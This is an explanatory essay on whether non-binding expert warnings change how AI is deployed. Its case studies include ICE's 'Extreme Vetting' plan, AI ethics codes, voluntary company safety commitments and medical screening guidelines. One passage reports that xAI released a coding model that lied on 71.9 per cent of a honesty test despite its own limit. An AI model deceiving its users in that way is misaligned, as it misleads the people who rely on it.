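# Do Non-Binding Expert Statements Change How AI Gets Deployed?

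## What expert statements are and how to tell whether they worked

An expert statement is a public warning or recommendation, made by people or bodies with recognised expertise, that nobody is legally required to follow. In artificial intelligence, such statements usually concern deployment, which means using a system on real people, cases or tasks, rather than building or studying it. The experts ask a deployer (the company, agency or professional that decides whether the system goes into use) to stop, wait or accept limits, but they cannot fine the deployer or switch the system off. People disagree about whether these statements change anything, partly because they have different ideas of what it would mean for one to work.

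The main kinds of expert statement differ in where their authority comes from. A professional or scientific society adopts a position statement through its own procedure, typically drafting by a committee and then a vote of the governing body. This takes a long time, and the society's members may treat the result as a professional norm. In a commissioned scientific review, a society or government asks a panel to read the research on a question, such as whether software can infer some trait from a face, and report what the evidence supports. A handful of people can write an open letter in a week, and readers judge it largely by who signed. A petition by a company's own staff is similar, but the signatories know the product from the inside and can refuse to work on it.

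Many of these documents feed into soft law: principles, codes, guidelines and commitments that set expectations but that no court can enforce by themselves.

### Who can give a statement force

Many people can turn an expert warning into an obligation. Legislators can write its content into a statute. Regulators can refuse to approve a product and cite the experts' finding as the reason. Judges can treat a professional society's position as evidence of the standard of care, which is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable professional or firm when deciding whether someone was negligent. Insurers can decline to cover the use or charge more for it. Licensing boards can discipline a doctor or teacher who goes ahead anyway, and journals can refuse to publish the research behind the system. Buyers, often public bodies, can write the experts' condition into their contracts.

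An enforcement hook is a rule or power that belongs to someone other than the deployer and creates negative consequences for ignoring an expert statement. According to one view, which has its own literature, hooks explain most of the difference between warnings that deployers heed and warnings that they ignore.

### A scale of uptake

Uptake is how far the deployer or a rule-maker did what the statement asked. Five steps cover the range:

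1. Ignored: the deployer carries on and gives no answer.
2. Acknowledged: the deployer or a rule-maker responds in public, but the use of the system stays as it was.
3. Changed in part or for a time: the deployer drops a feature, narrows the use or pauses it, or makes a larger change that later lapses.
4. Withdrawn or redesigned: the deployer ends the use, or rebuilds the system so that the objection no longer applies, and the change lasts.
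5. Written into a binding rule: a legislator, regulator, court or other holder of a hook makes the recommendation an obligation.

A score of whether a statement worked should include a date, because a deployer can withdraw a system one year and bring it back a few years later. The score also depends on what the experts asked for, since a pause meets a request for a pause but falls well short of a demand for a ban.

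### Telling influence from coincidence

A high score does not show that the statement caused the outcome. Companies drop products that lose money, and agencies drop projects after embarrassing court rulings or news coverage. A rival cause is another event, such as a scandal, lawsuit or protest, that could explain the outcome without the statement. Four checks help distinguish the statement's effect from that of rival causes.

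The order of events is the easiest to establish. A decision made before the statement cannot be its effect. A decision made afterward does not prove that the statement had influence, and the case is weaker if the project was already faltering.

The next test is whether the decision-maker cited the statement. Internal records are better evidence than press releases, because an agency has reasons not to credit its critics in public, and a company may publicly credit respectable scientists for a decision it made to save money.

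An evaluator also has to list and date the rival causes, as with the statement. These causes are not always independent of the statement. A legislative hearing, for example, may be a rival cause, or it may be how the experts' argument reached the deployer.

The last and hardest check is to find a comparable system that was not the subject of an expert statement and see what happened to it. If the outcome was the same for both systems, the statement probably mattered less than it seemed to.

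### The Extreme Vetting Initiative

In July 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that pursues immigration violations inside the country, invited technology firms to a two-day event near Washington. It wanted a system to check foreign visitors automatically, from the visa application to the end of their stay. According to planning documents that accompany The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's "Extreme Vetting" Program* (2017), the software had to estimate each applicant's probability of becoming a "positively contributing member of society", judge their ability to contribute to national interests, and predict whether they intended to commit a crime or an act of terrorism after entry. *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) traces this wording to President Trump's first travel ban.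 The contractor would use whatever it could find online without a password, including social media, blogs and academic websites.

ICE told vendors to expect more than 1.5 million records a year and said the contractor would have to produce at least 10,000 investigative leads in that time, according to Homeland Security Investigations' *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017). One vendor asked whether ICE remembered that the American Civil Liberties Union had shut down a similar FBI project five years earlier. ICE replied that it expected legislation on the matter at some point, and described the lack of any enforceable limit in the meantime: "We will continue to do it until someone says that we can't."

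On 16 November 2017, 54 specialists in computer science, engineering, mathematics and related fields sent DHS an open letter. The Intercept's *Trump's "Extreme-Vetting" Software Will Discriminate Against Immigrants* gives its central claim, that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of the traits ICE wanted to measure. The signatories argued that nobody has defined a positive contribution to society, so nobody can measure it directly. A programmer must therefore pick a proxy that is easy to observe but may have little to do with the trait, such as income for contribution, or a Facebook post criticising US foreign policy for a threat to the national interest. The software would then apply that arbitrary choice to everyone, and the output would look objective.

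Two of the signatories, David Robinson and Kristian Lum, added a statistical objection in interviews. Very few immigrants have ever attempted terrorism, so software has almost no examples to learn from, and a tool that flags even a small share of future attackers will also flag a great many harmless people. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of 1.5 million people were planning an attack, and a tool caught all 15 while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 15,000 innocent people, a thousand for every real attacker, and no tool at the time was nearly that accurate.

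In May 2018 ICE dropped the automated part. IAPP's *ICE drops machine learning extreme vetting tech request* quotes a spokeswoman, via the Washington Post, as saying that the agency had gathered information on "current technological capabilities" and "shifted from a technology-based contract to a labor contract". About 180 people would instead monitor the social media of some 10,000 visitors whom ICE had flagged as high-risk.

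Much of the plan survived. POGO's *ICE Backs Down on “Extreme Vetting” Automated Social Media Scanning*, from a government watchdog group that had campaigned against the plan, called the change a significant victory but objected that ICE had kept the figure of 10,000 without saying what made a person a risk. ICE said the human monitors would have no quota. Human Rights Watch's *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug on High-Tech ‘Extreme Vetting’* reported that the screeners would still apply the travel-ban criteria by hand, but POGO noted that ICE had not said whether they would. A General Dynamics company won the contract. Sharma puts its value at $113 million, while procurement records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later obtained through a lawsuit put it at about $101 million. Signatories and campaigners had hoped contractors would avoid the work, but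 a losing bidder challenged the award.

### What moved ICE

The letter could have influenced ICE, which backed down six months after receiving it. But the plan was never firm. In July 2017 ICE was still telling vendors that it was in the planning phase and had not settled its requirements, and an agency can easily drop a feature at that stage.

ICE did not credit the experts. Sharma found that DHS withdrew the request without acknowledging its critics, and that ICE said it could find no "out of the box" product good enough. But in an internal email among EFF's records, an ICE official recalls "significant pushback from a variety channels, including Congress" in the months after the industry event, and says that "as a result" ICE changed its strategy and renamed the programme. This email is the best piece of evidence in the case, because the official was explaining the history to colleagues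 rather than trying to persuade the public. It supports the view that outside pressure mattered and that technical limits were not the only reason for the change. However, the official names Congress and not the 54 experts as a source of that pressure.

Many other causes are possible. On the same day as the experts' letter, 56 civil-rights and other organisations sent DHS a parallel letter, and activists asked IBM to renounce interest in the contract, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Experts & Civil Rights Groups to DHS* (2017). Richmond, California, blacklisted any vendor that worked for ICE on extreme vetting, although a small city's purchases are small compared with a federal contract of this size. Opinion in Congress had also shifted. In December 2015, after the San Bernardino attack, 25 senators had asked DHS to do more social media screening, but by the spring of 2018 the senior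 Democrats on the House homeland security committee were writing to the DHS secretary to demand a halt.

The technology was also performing poorly, so ICE could have reached its stated conclusion without the experts' letter. Nine months before the letter, the DHS inspector general's *DHS’ Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017) reported that the immigration-benefits agency had judged one automated tool not viable because the accounts it found often did not belong to the applicant. It also reported that officials had set no measure of success for the department's trials of social media screening. In Truthout's *Extreme digital vetting of visitors to the US moves forward*, an ICE official conceded in November 2017 that social media alone had not yet provided a reason to refuse anyone a visa.

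Giant Oak Search Technology, or GOST, is a useful comparison. It searches social media and other sources and ranks people from 0 to 100 by their relevance to the user's mission, and an analyst then gives each result a thumbs up or down. Documents behind 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Database for Finding ‘Derogatory’ Online Speech* show that DHS had used it since 2014, and a contract ran until August 2022. The open letter concerned a different system, and DHS kept using GOST through the 2018 retreat. This is consistent with public criticism having stopped the system it was aimed at. It is equally consistent with ICE's explanation, since ranking search results is much easier than predicting whether someone will be a good member of society.

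The letter was probably one of several pressures that led ICE to back down, most likely through its influence on Congress. Representative Bennie Thompson responded to ICE's decision in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program* (2018). He objected to the plan on constitutional grounds, but also said that automated searches would never have been effective and that dozens of technology and civil liberties experts agreed. The experts had given politicians a reason to oppose the plan that did not depend on their views on immigration.

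### The return of automated screening

EFF concluded from its records that the only real change in 2018 was the name. That is fair about monitoring, which continued under President Biden, but ICE did drop prediction.

Automated screening of visa holders returned in March 2025. State Department officials told Axios (*State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, 2025) that a programme called "Catch and Revoke" would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terror groups. One official said it would be negligent to ignore public information that AI tools could bring in. That spring, the law firm Jackson Lewis reported about 300 revoked visas in *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off*. The figure covers the whole initiative, which also used arrest records and news reports, so it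 is not the number of people identified by software. In April 2025, ICE gave the data company Palantir $30 million to build a platform that helps it find people, including those who have overstayed their visas.

For 2026, the evidence on automation comes mostly from litigation. Three unions sued in October 2025, alleging that the government uses AI to watch the online speech of every visa holder in the country, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. A year later the court let the case go forward, as the unions' lawyers at EFF reported in Femia (2026), *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, but it did not rule on whether the allegations are true. Screening of applicants has meanwhile widened. By October 2026 foreign journalists had to make their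 profiles public, as H-1B workers and students already did, according to IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026). That requirement does not show whether software reads the profiles.

Step three on the scale is a better score than step four, withdrawn or redesigned. The experts had called on DHS to end the initiative, and ICE ended only part of it, the automated prediction they had attacked. That could have justified step four in May 2018, but seven years later the government was again using AI to search people's social media posts for grounds to remove them. One could still defend step four on the grounds that the State Department is a different deployer and that spotting support for Hamas is a different task from forecasting a person's worth to society. But the new programme depends on much the same inference from what people write to whether they are dangerous, and the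 letter's own example of a bad proxy was a post criticising US foreign policy.

ICE said in 2018 that the technology was not good enough, a reason that stops applying once the technology improves. The signatories' deeper objection, that nobody can define the trait, would still have applied, but ICE never accepted it and nobody wrote it into a rule. Officials in 2025 therefore had nothing to repeal. An internal policy might not have stopped them either. In a July 2026 lawsuit, the Electronic Privacy Information Center alleges that DHS quietly rescinded its own 2023 directive on face recognition, which DHS could cancel by itself.

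## The view that statements without force change little

Some scholars think that a warning nobody can enforce will rarely change what a company or agency does. They expect most deployers to behave like ICE, which told vendors in 2017 that it would keep collecting data until someone said it could not. They developed this argument mostly about AI ethics principles, the lists of values such as fairness and privacy that companies, governments and professional bodies began to publish in large numbers around 2017. An expert statement is usually narrower than a list of principles, but neither is enforceable by itself.

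### Why the sceptics expect so little

AI guidelines had largely converged on principles similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such principles work better in medicine because it has four supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. They inherit norms that the profession has revised over centuries, often after scandals. Ethics committees and professional boards turn general principles into rules for particular cases, and courts and licensing boards can punish a doctor who breaks them. A software company owes its first duty to shareholders, and its engineers generally need no licence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional societies in computing, can expel a member for breaching its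 code of ethics, but that person can keep working as before.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions in the field. His answer was "No, most often not". Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in about 80 per cent of the documents, and he pointed out that engineers can offer technical fixes for these values. Almost no guideline discussed political abuse of AI, and none mentioned industry funding of research. He thought commercial logic overwhelms ethics in practice, and he compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane, an image from the sociologist Ulrich Beck.

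In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) called AI ethics principles meaningless because people can define terms like "fairness" to suit themselves, and isolated because the industry and the degree courses that feed it largely ignore ethics. He also called them toothless, citing an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects, which would have had no power to veto any of them.

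Expert statements without force change little mostly because the organizations that would pay to follow them are not the ones harmed. Suppose experts warn that a lender's software wrongly refuses loans to some applicants. The lender would pay for the repair, while the refused applicants bear the harm, often without knowing why they were refused. Nobody has the job of checking whether the lender fixes the problem. If the warning only asks the lender to be "fair", the lender can pick a definition of fairness that its software already meets and announce that it complies.

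A self-interested lender will fix a problem only if *c* < *p* × *L*, where *c* is the cost of the repair, *p* is the chance that someone exposes the problem, and *L* is what the lender would then lose. Say the repair costs $2 million, a scandal would cost $20 million, and the chance of exposure is 5 per cent. The expected loss is $1 million, so the lender doesn't make the repair. Vague wording in a statement lowers *p* further. *L* also shrinks over time because, as Mittelstadt observed, reputational risk matters only while the public remembers.

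Companies can even profit from endorsing principles. Mittelstadt wrote that signing a code with no enforceable duties "costs developers nothing" but can bring trust and a better reputation. Critics call this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of documents from around the world, describes a worry about "window dressing" that leaves unethical uses in place. Hagendorff sees the main benefit to companies as convincing legislators that the industry can govern itself. Munn called the principles a "dangerous distraction" that draws money and people away from more effective work. He did not measure how much they divert, and an open letter that a few people write in a week can't divert much.

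### The experiment on the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) report the best-known experiment in this debate in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards, and the other half that it was built on the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code and a link to the full text.

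Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, on subjects such as collecting user data, taking code home and being honest with a customer. For each one they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Neither students' nor professionals' answers differed significantly between the two groups in any scenario. One scenario resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut pollution only during inspections. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would build the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

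That result is unsettling, but it supports less than the sceptics conclude from it. Hagendorff summarised it as showing that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", but the researchers reported only that they found no evidence of an effect, and groups this small could easily miss one. By a rough calculation, comparing two groups of about 50 people reliably detects only gaps of nearly 30 percentage points or more on any one question, and the correction for running 11 tests raises that threshold. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, and allowed only two courses of action. The comparison group had heard about strong ethical standards too, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with silence.

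Research outside computing is mixed. McNamara and his co-authors list several studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code of ethics was present, and others that found no effect. The most useful evidence is a meta-analysis, cited by Mittelstadt, which found that simply having a code does not measurably change how often people behave unethically, but that codes do help when organisations build them into their culture and actively enforce them. This fits the sceptics' view well, but limits it, since a code can work if someone enforces it.

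### How much AI soft law has any enforcement

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University compiled a database of 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019 and summarised it in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 90 per cent dated from 2017 or later. Only about 30 per cent publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism.

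Even that figure overstates how many of the programmes could force anyone to comply. *Soft law 2.0*, which describes the same database, counts staff training, internal committees and budgets as mechanisms, alongside outside verification. A company that promises to train its staff therefore counts as having a mechanism, although nobody outside the company can do anything if the training never happens. Some programmes may, however, have mechanisms that they do not mention publicly. A separate count of 200 AI ethics documents, in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found that 98 per cent create no legal obligation and only 4.5 per cent propose stricter regulation.

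### What companies did about their White House promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. Nobody had the job of monitoring compliance. These are company promises, not expert statements, so they are indirect evidence. But a company that neglects a promise it signed in public seems unlikely to follow outside experts' advice more closely.

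*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

The pattern roughly fits the cost argument. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also promotes the models. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

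Secrecy explains some of this, since a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so the scores measure only what they proved in public, and they may have done more. Some scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The vague wording also made scoring difficult, and two researchers who scored every item independently disagreed on about a quarter of them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

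The scores cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, some of the promises the White House obtained covered things the companies were already doing.

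More recently, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated the White House promises together with later company safety policies on six criteria of good governance, and judged them "failing" on four and "strained" on two. Its main criticism is that the companies define safety, test themselves, interpret the results and change the terms on their own.

Companies have kept clearer promises somewhat better, but not well. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how they will test for and respond to severe risks. Four more joined later. Publication is easy to check, yet *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, counted only 12 companies that had published a framework.

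A published framework may not bind the company that wrote it either. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes xAI's framework of August 2025, which barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could spot the problem because the limit was an exact number, but the limit did not stop the release. Gallagher's other cases include Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

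### How far the argument reaches

Most of this evidence concerns general instructions rather than warnings against a particular product. Only 12 of the 634 programmes in the Arizona State database were voluntary moratoria or bans, and most of the rest told people how to behave in general. The 54 experts who wrote to DHS about extreme vetting asked it to abandon a particular system, and anyone could see whether it had. Their request was mostly free of the vagueness that sceptics give as one reason such statements change little.

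A specific warning can also change the deployer's calculation. If experts tell journalists and regulators what to look for in the lender's software, the chance of exposure might rise from 5 to 15 per cent. The expected loss is then $3 million, more than the repair costs, so the lender should make the repair even though the experts have no power over it. This depends on exposure being costly enough, and xAI apparently did not find it so.

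McNamara and colleagues found a hint that specific cases work better than general codes. Nineteen of their students recognised the Dieselgate story, and none of those 19 would build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggested that showing developers how their choices resemble notorious cases may influence them more than a code does. But they did not randomly assign students to know the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Only one of the professionals mentioned the story, too few to show whether the pattern holds for them.

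An average near zero can also hide a few large effects. Suppose 97 of 100 warnings do nothing and the other three each stop a system that would have harmed a million people. Issuing all 100 would still be well worth the effort. The sceptics have good evidence about the typical warning but much less about the rare successes, since nobody in this literature took a large sample of specific warnings and followed each one to its outcome.

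Hagendorff concedes some exceptions, including Google's withdrawal from Maven, a US military AI project, after its employees protested. He adds that economic logic could also explain the withdrawal, because Google feared for its reputation. That may well be right, but if reputation counts as force, any statement that worked must have had force, and the claim that statements without force change little is close to true by definition. If only legal penalties count, Maven is a counterexample. A testable version of the claim would have to specify in advance which deployers will listen. The cost argument suggests those who can still comply cheaply and who have staff, customers or funders who care. ICE in 2017 fits that description, because it had not yet settled its requirements and had to answer to Congress.

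Marchant draws a different lesson from his own database. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he argues that soft law can get its enforcement from elsewhere. Leading journals, for example, publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. He admits that it is harder to get companies to follow AI guidelines that hurt profits. But his point weakens the sceptics' case from the 30 per cent figure, because enforcement often comes from someone other than the experts, and a statement's text may not mention it. Even vague principles can help someone with power inside a company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors test a system against the company's declared principles before launch.

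The evidence is also mixed on whether soft law keeps binding law away. Gallagher notes that California and New York have built frontier AI statutes around the safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. The voluntary stage therefore did not prevent legislation in those states, but it did shape the statutes, which leave the companies to write most of the content.

Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine yields a testable prediction. If medical principles affect practice because of the supports around them, a clinical recommendation should change practice more when a payment rule backs it than when doctors are free to ignore it.

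## The view that statements work when an institution adopts them

On this view, an expert statement can matter even if every deployer ignores it, as long as an institution with power over deployers turns some of its recommendations into enforceable rules.

### How experts come to shape the rules

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of this process in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*. Governments often face problems they do not understand, such as what is killing the fish in a shared sea, and their leaders ask for advice. Experts who already agree can tell them what the problem is, what their country stands to lose and which remedies are worth considering. Haas called such a group an epistemic community. Its members may come from different professions and countries, but they share values, beliefs about causes and standards of evidence, and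 they want the same kind of policy. Some take jobs in ministries and international agencies, where they can write their advice into the rules.

Haas had earlier studied the Mediterranean Action Plan, a 1970s agreement to clean up the Mediterranean. He argued that the plan gave ecologists and marine scientists influence inside their own governments, which then adopted stricter pollution controls. A sceptic could reply that these governments gave the scientists influence because they were already inclined to act. The theory implies that experts will have little effect when they disagree among themselves, or when leaders already know what they want.

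### Indirect enforcement

Marchant and other defenders of soft law make a similar argument about a wider range of institutions, including insurers and buyers. Besides raising premiums or setting contract terms, institutions can enforce guidelines in less obvious ways. A regulator can accept compliance with a guideline as evidence that a product is safe. If a company publicly promises to follow a code and then doesn't, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission can treat it as having deceived its customers. Medical journals used similar leverage when they refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

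In the earlier example, a lender would not spend $2 million to repair unfair software because its expected loss from exposure was only $1 million. If its insurer adds $1.5 million to the premium until the lender follows the experts' advice, the expected cost of ignoring them rises to $2.5 million, and the lender makes the repair.

This only works if the insurer can tell whether the lender has complied. Experts who want others to enforce their advice therefore have a reason to write advice that an outsider can check, such as "compare refusal rates for men and women every year". Marchant argues mostly from examples, which show that indirect enforcement happens but not how often.

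### How a guideline becomes evidence in court

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable doctor would have done, and harmed her as a result. Jurors rarely know what a reasonable doctor would have done, so both sides call doctors as expert witnesses. The patient's witness can cite a professional society's guideline and testify that competent doctors follow it. The defence can still argue that the patient was unusual, that the advice was out of date, or that another respected body advised the opposite. A doctor who followed the guideline can also cite it in their own defence.

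A warning against a common practice carries less weight at first. Many US courts judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do, so if nearly all of them ignore the warning, ignoring it looks reasonable. Courts have more freedom with other trades. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather reports. Tug owners did not yet generally supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what is reasonable. That reasoning would help someone suing an AI deployer over a use that experts had condemned but all its competitors had adopted. Different rules apply to claims that a product was defective.

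### Colorectal screening from age 45

Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine implied that a recommendation changes practice more when a payment rule backs it. Colorectal cancer screening in the United States is close to a test of this, because two expert bodies gave the same advice three years apart and only the second could require insurers to pay for the screening.

In May 2018 the American Cancer Society, a charity, advised people at average risk to start screening for colorectal cancer at 45 instead of 50. In May 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts, gave the same advice a B grade. Under the Affordable Care Act, most insurers must cover any preventive service that the panel grades A or B, at no cost to the patient.

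*USPSTF Colorectal Cancer Screening Recommendation and Uptake* (Siddique, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined insurance claims for 10.2 million people aged 45 to 49 with Blue Cross Blue Shield plans. For each two-month period from 2017 to 2022, it calculated what share of people who had not been tested in the past year got a test, leaving out tests that followed symptoms. The share was 0.57 per cent before the Cancer Society's advice and 0.58 per cent in the 20 months after it. In the 20 months after the Task Force's recommendation it averaged 1.58 per cent, and by the end of 2022 it had reached 2.37 per cent, about four times the level before the recommendation.

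That was almost the same as the 2.40 per cent for people aged 50 to 75, but the younger group had not caught up. Many older people had already had a colonoscopy, which they need only every ten years. Only 13.9 per cent of the younger group got a screening test before turning 50.

The American Cancer Society's own researchers found that its advice did work. In the 2018 household survey described in the society's *Recent Screening Rose among People under 50* (2019), the share of people aged 45 to 49 who reported a test in the past year rose from 4.8 per cent in the first quarter to 11.7 per cent in the fourth, while the share among people in their fifties did not rise. But the survey covered only about 5,800 people aged 45 to 59, so each quarterly figure for the younger group probably rests on a few hundred answers. The researchers also thought the publicity might have prompted tests in people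 with symptoms, whom Siddique and colleagues left out.

The claims data are more convincing because they count actual tests among millions of people. A rate of 0.58 per cent every two months is about 3.5 per cent a year, far below 11.7 per cent. A later national survey, reported in HealthDay's *Local colorectal cancer incidence on the rise*, also fits the claims data better. In that survey, 20.8 per cent of people aged 45 to 49 were up to date with screening in 2019, 19.7 per cent in 2021 and 33.7 per cent in 2023.

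The pandemic complicates the comparison because screening in the younger group fell to 0.24 per cent in March and April 2020, so some of the later rise could be people catching up. However, screening in that group had returned to its earlier level by September 2020, and the rate among people aged 50 to 75 stayed fairly stable after that summer. AJMC's *Colorectal Cancer Screening In Younger Adults Increases After Guideline Changes* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,350 hospitals in which monthly screenings rose by 955 per cent among people aged 45 to 49 and by 46 per cent among those aged 50 to 75. The researchers thought some growth before 2021 might reflect early uptake of the Cancer Society's advice.

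The effect of the payment rule is harder to separate from that of the Task Force's authority. Insurers had until 2023 to comply, according to the Colorectal Cancer Alliance, a patient group, so the rise that Siddique and colleagues measured came before the deadline. Eight of the largest insurers had begun paying early, while the Alliance's volunteers lobbied them and secured almost 200 television news stories. Insurers may have moved early because they would soon have to pay anyway, in which case the rule had an effect before the deadline. Doctors may also trust the Task Force more than a charity, or may have waited until both bodies agreed. Siddique and colleagues did not know what each person's plan covered, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

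The Task Force published its draft in 2020, and Fight Colorectal Cancer (2020), another patient group, explained that insurers would not have to change anything until the panel finalised it. The draft therefore had much of the panel's authority but no legal force, and screening stayed roughly flat until the final version. This suggests that screening rose because insurers had to pay for it, although the pandemic was still going on and many doctors may not act on drafts.

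Earlier research suggests that payment rules can do little by themselves. *Health Policy and Screening for Colorectal Cancer in the United States* reports that when the Affordable Care Act first made screening free, colonoscopy rates among one insurer's customers rose 3.1 per cent more in plans that had to follow the rule than in exempt plans, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But that rule mostly removed a patient's share of the bill for a test that guidelines already recommended, whereas a 47-year-old in 2019 might have had to pay the whole bill.

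The Task Force's adoption clearly mattered more than the Cancer Society's advice, at least among privately insured people, probably in large part because of the payment rule. The Cancer Society may still deserve some credit if its advice encouraged the Task Force to reconsider the starting age.

### Choosing Wisely

Most AI warnings are meant to get deployers to stop doing something. Choosing Wisely, a campaign to get doctors to do less, is therefore a closer match than screening, which requires them to do more. The ABIM Foundation, a charity linked to the board that certifies US internists, started the campaign in 2012. Medical societies each published a short list of tests and treatments that patients often do not need, such as scans for an ordinary headache. No insurer had to stop paying for them, so a doctor who followed the list could lose income.

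In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Alan Rosenberg and colleagues tracked seven of the listed services using claims from about 25 million members of Anthem health plans. Scans for uncomplicated headaches fell from 14.9 to 13.4 per cent of patients, and heart imaging for people with no history of heart disease fell from 10.8 to 9.7 per cent. Two of the discouraged services became more common, including testing women under 30 for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which rose from 4.8 to 6.0 per cent. The other three barely changed. The data stop in 2013, so they capture only the early effect, and without a comparison group the small falls may have other causes.

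A 2021 review in the *Milbank Quarterly*, by Betsy Cliff and colleagues, concluded that publishing the lists was unlikely to reduce unnecessary care by itself. Hospitals and clinics did better when they acted on the lists, for instance by adding warnings to the software doctors use to order tests or by showing doctors how often they ordered those tests. Hospitals that tried this and failed may have been less likely to publish their results, so the review probably makes the method look better than it is. Still, an institution can sometimes give a statement effect without legal power, as when a hospital changes its ordering screen.

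### Who could do this for AI

At least one law could already be used to enforce expert advice on AI. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their riskiest general-purpose models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which tests those are. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, help settle such questions.

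Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, pulling it together and agreeing on what it shows. Researchers produce a great deal, with over 25,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, but AI has no established way to certify which evidence is good enough for policy. Health researchers have GRADE, a system for rating the quality of evidence. The International AI Safety Report pulls evidence together, and its 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, choose sources using their own judgement of originality, impact and openness about methods. Bommasani found no established process for reaching agreement.

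His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects the authors. The authors reach conclusions by discussion rather than voting, use fixed terms for how likely something is, and record dissent. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Once governments have endorsed the text, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations, and they find it harder to dismiss because they negotiated every line.

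For NeurIPS, Bommasani suggests cheap trials: a year-round working group, a track for papers that try to build consensus, and a public debate with surveys of researchers before and after. He would start with technical questions, such as which model tests to trust, or whether the computing power used to train a model is a good indicator of how dangerous it is.

Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside the conference's scope. He answers that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and has broadened what it covers many times. A more serious objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. By Haas's definition they are not yet an epistemic community on the largest questions, because they do not share beliefs about what advanced AI will cause. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first, and that people who expect different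 futures can still agree on how to measure what happens.

Bommasani admits that the IPCC's search for consensus can lead it to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS consensus would therefore help least with the gravest warnings. The conference also depends heavily on money from AI companies. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can handle this, but a regulator or judge might well doubt the conference's verdict on the industry's products. The UN has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, partly inspired by the IPCC.

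### Institutions choose which experts to believe

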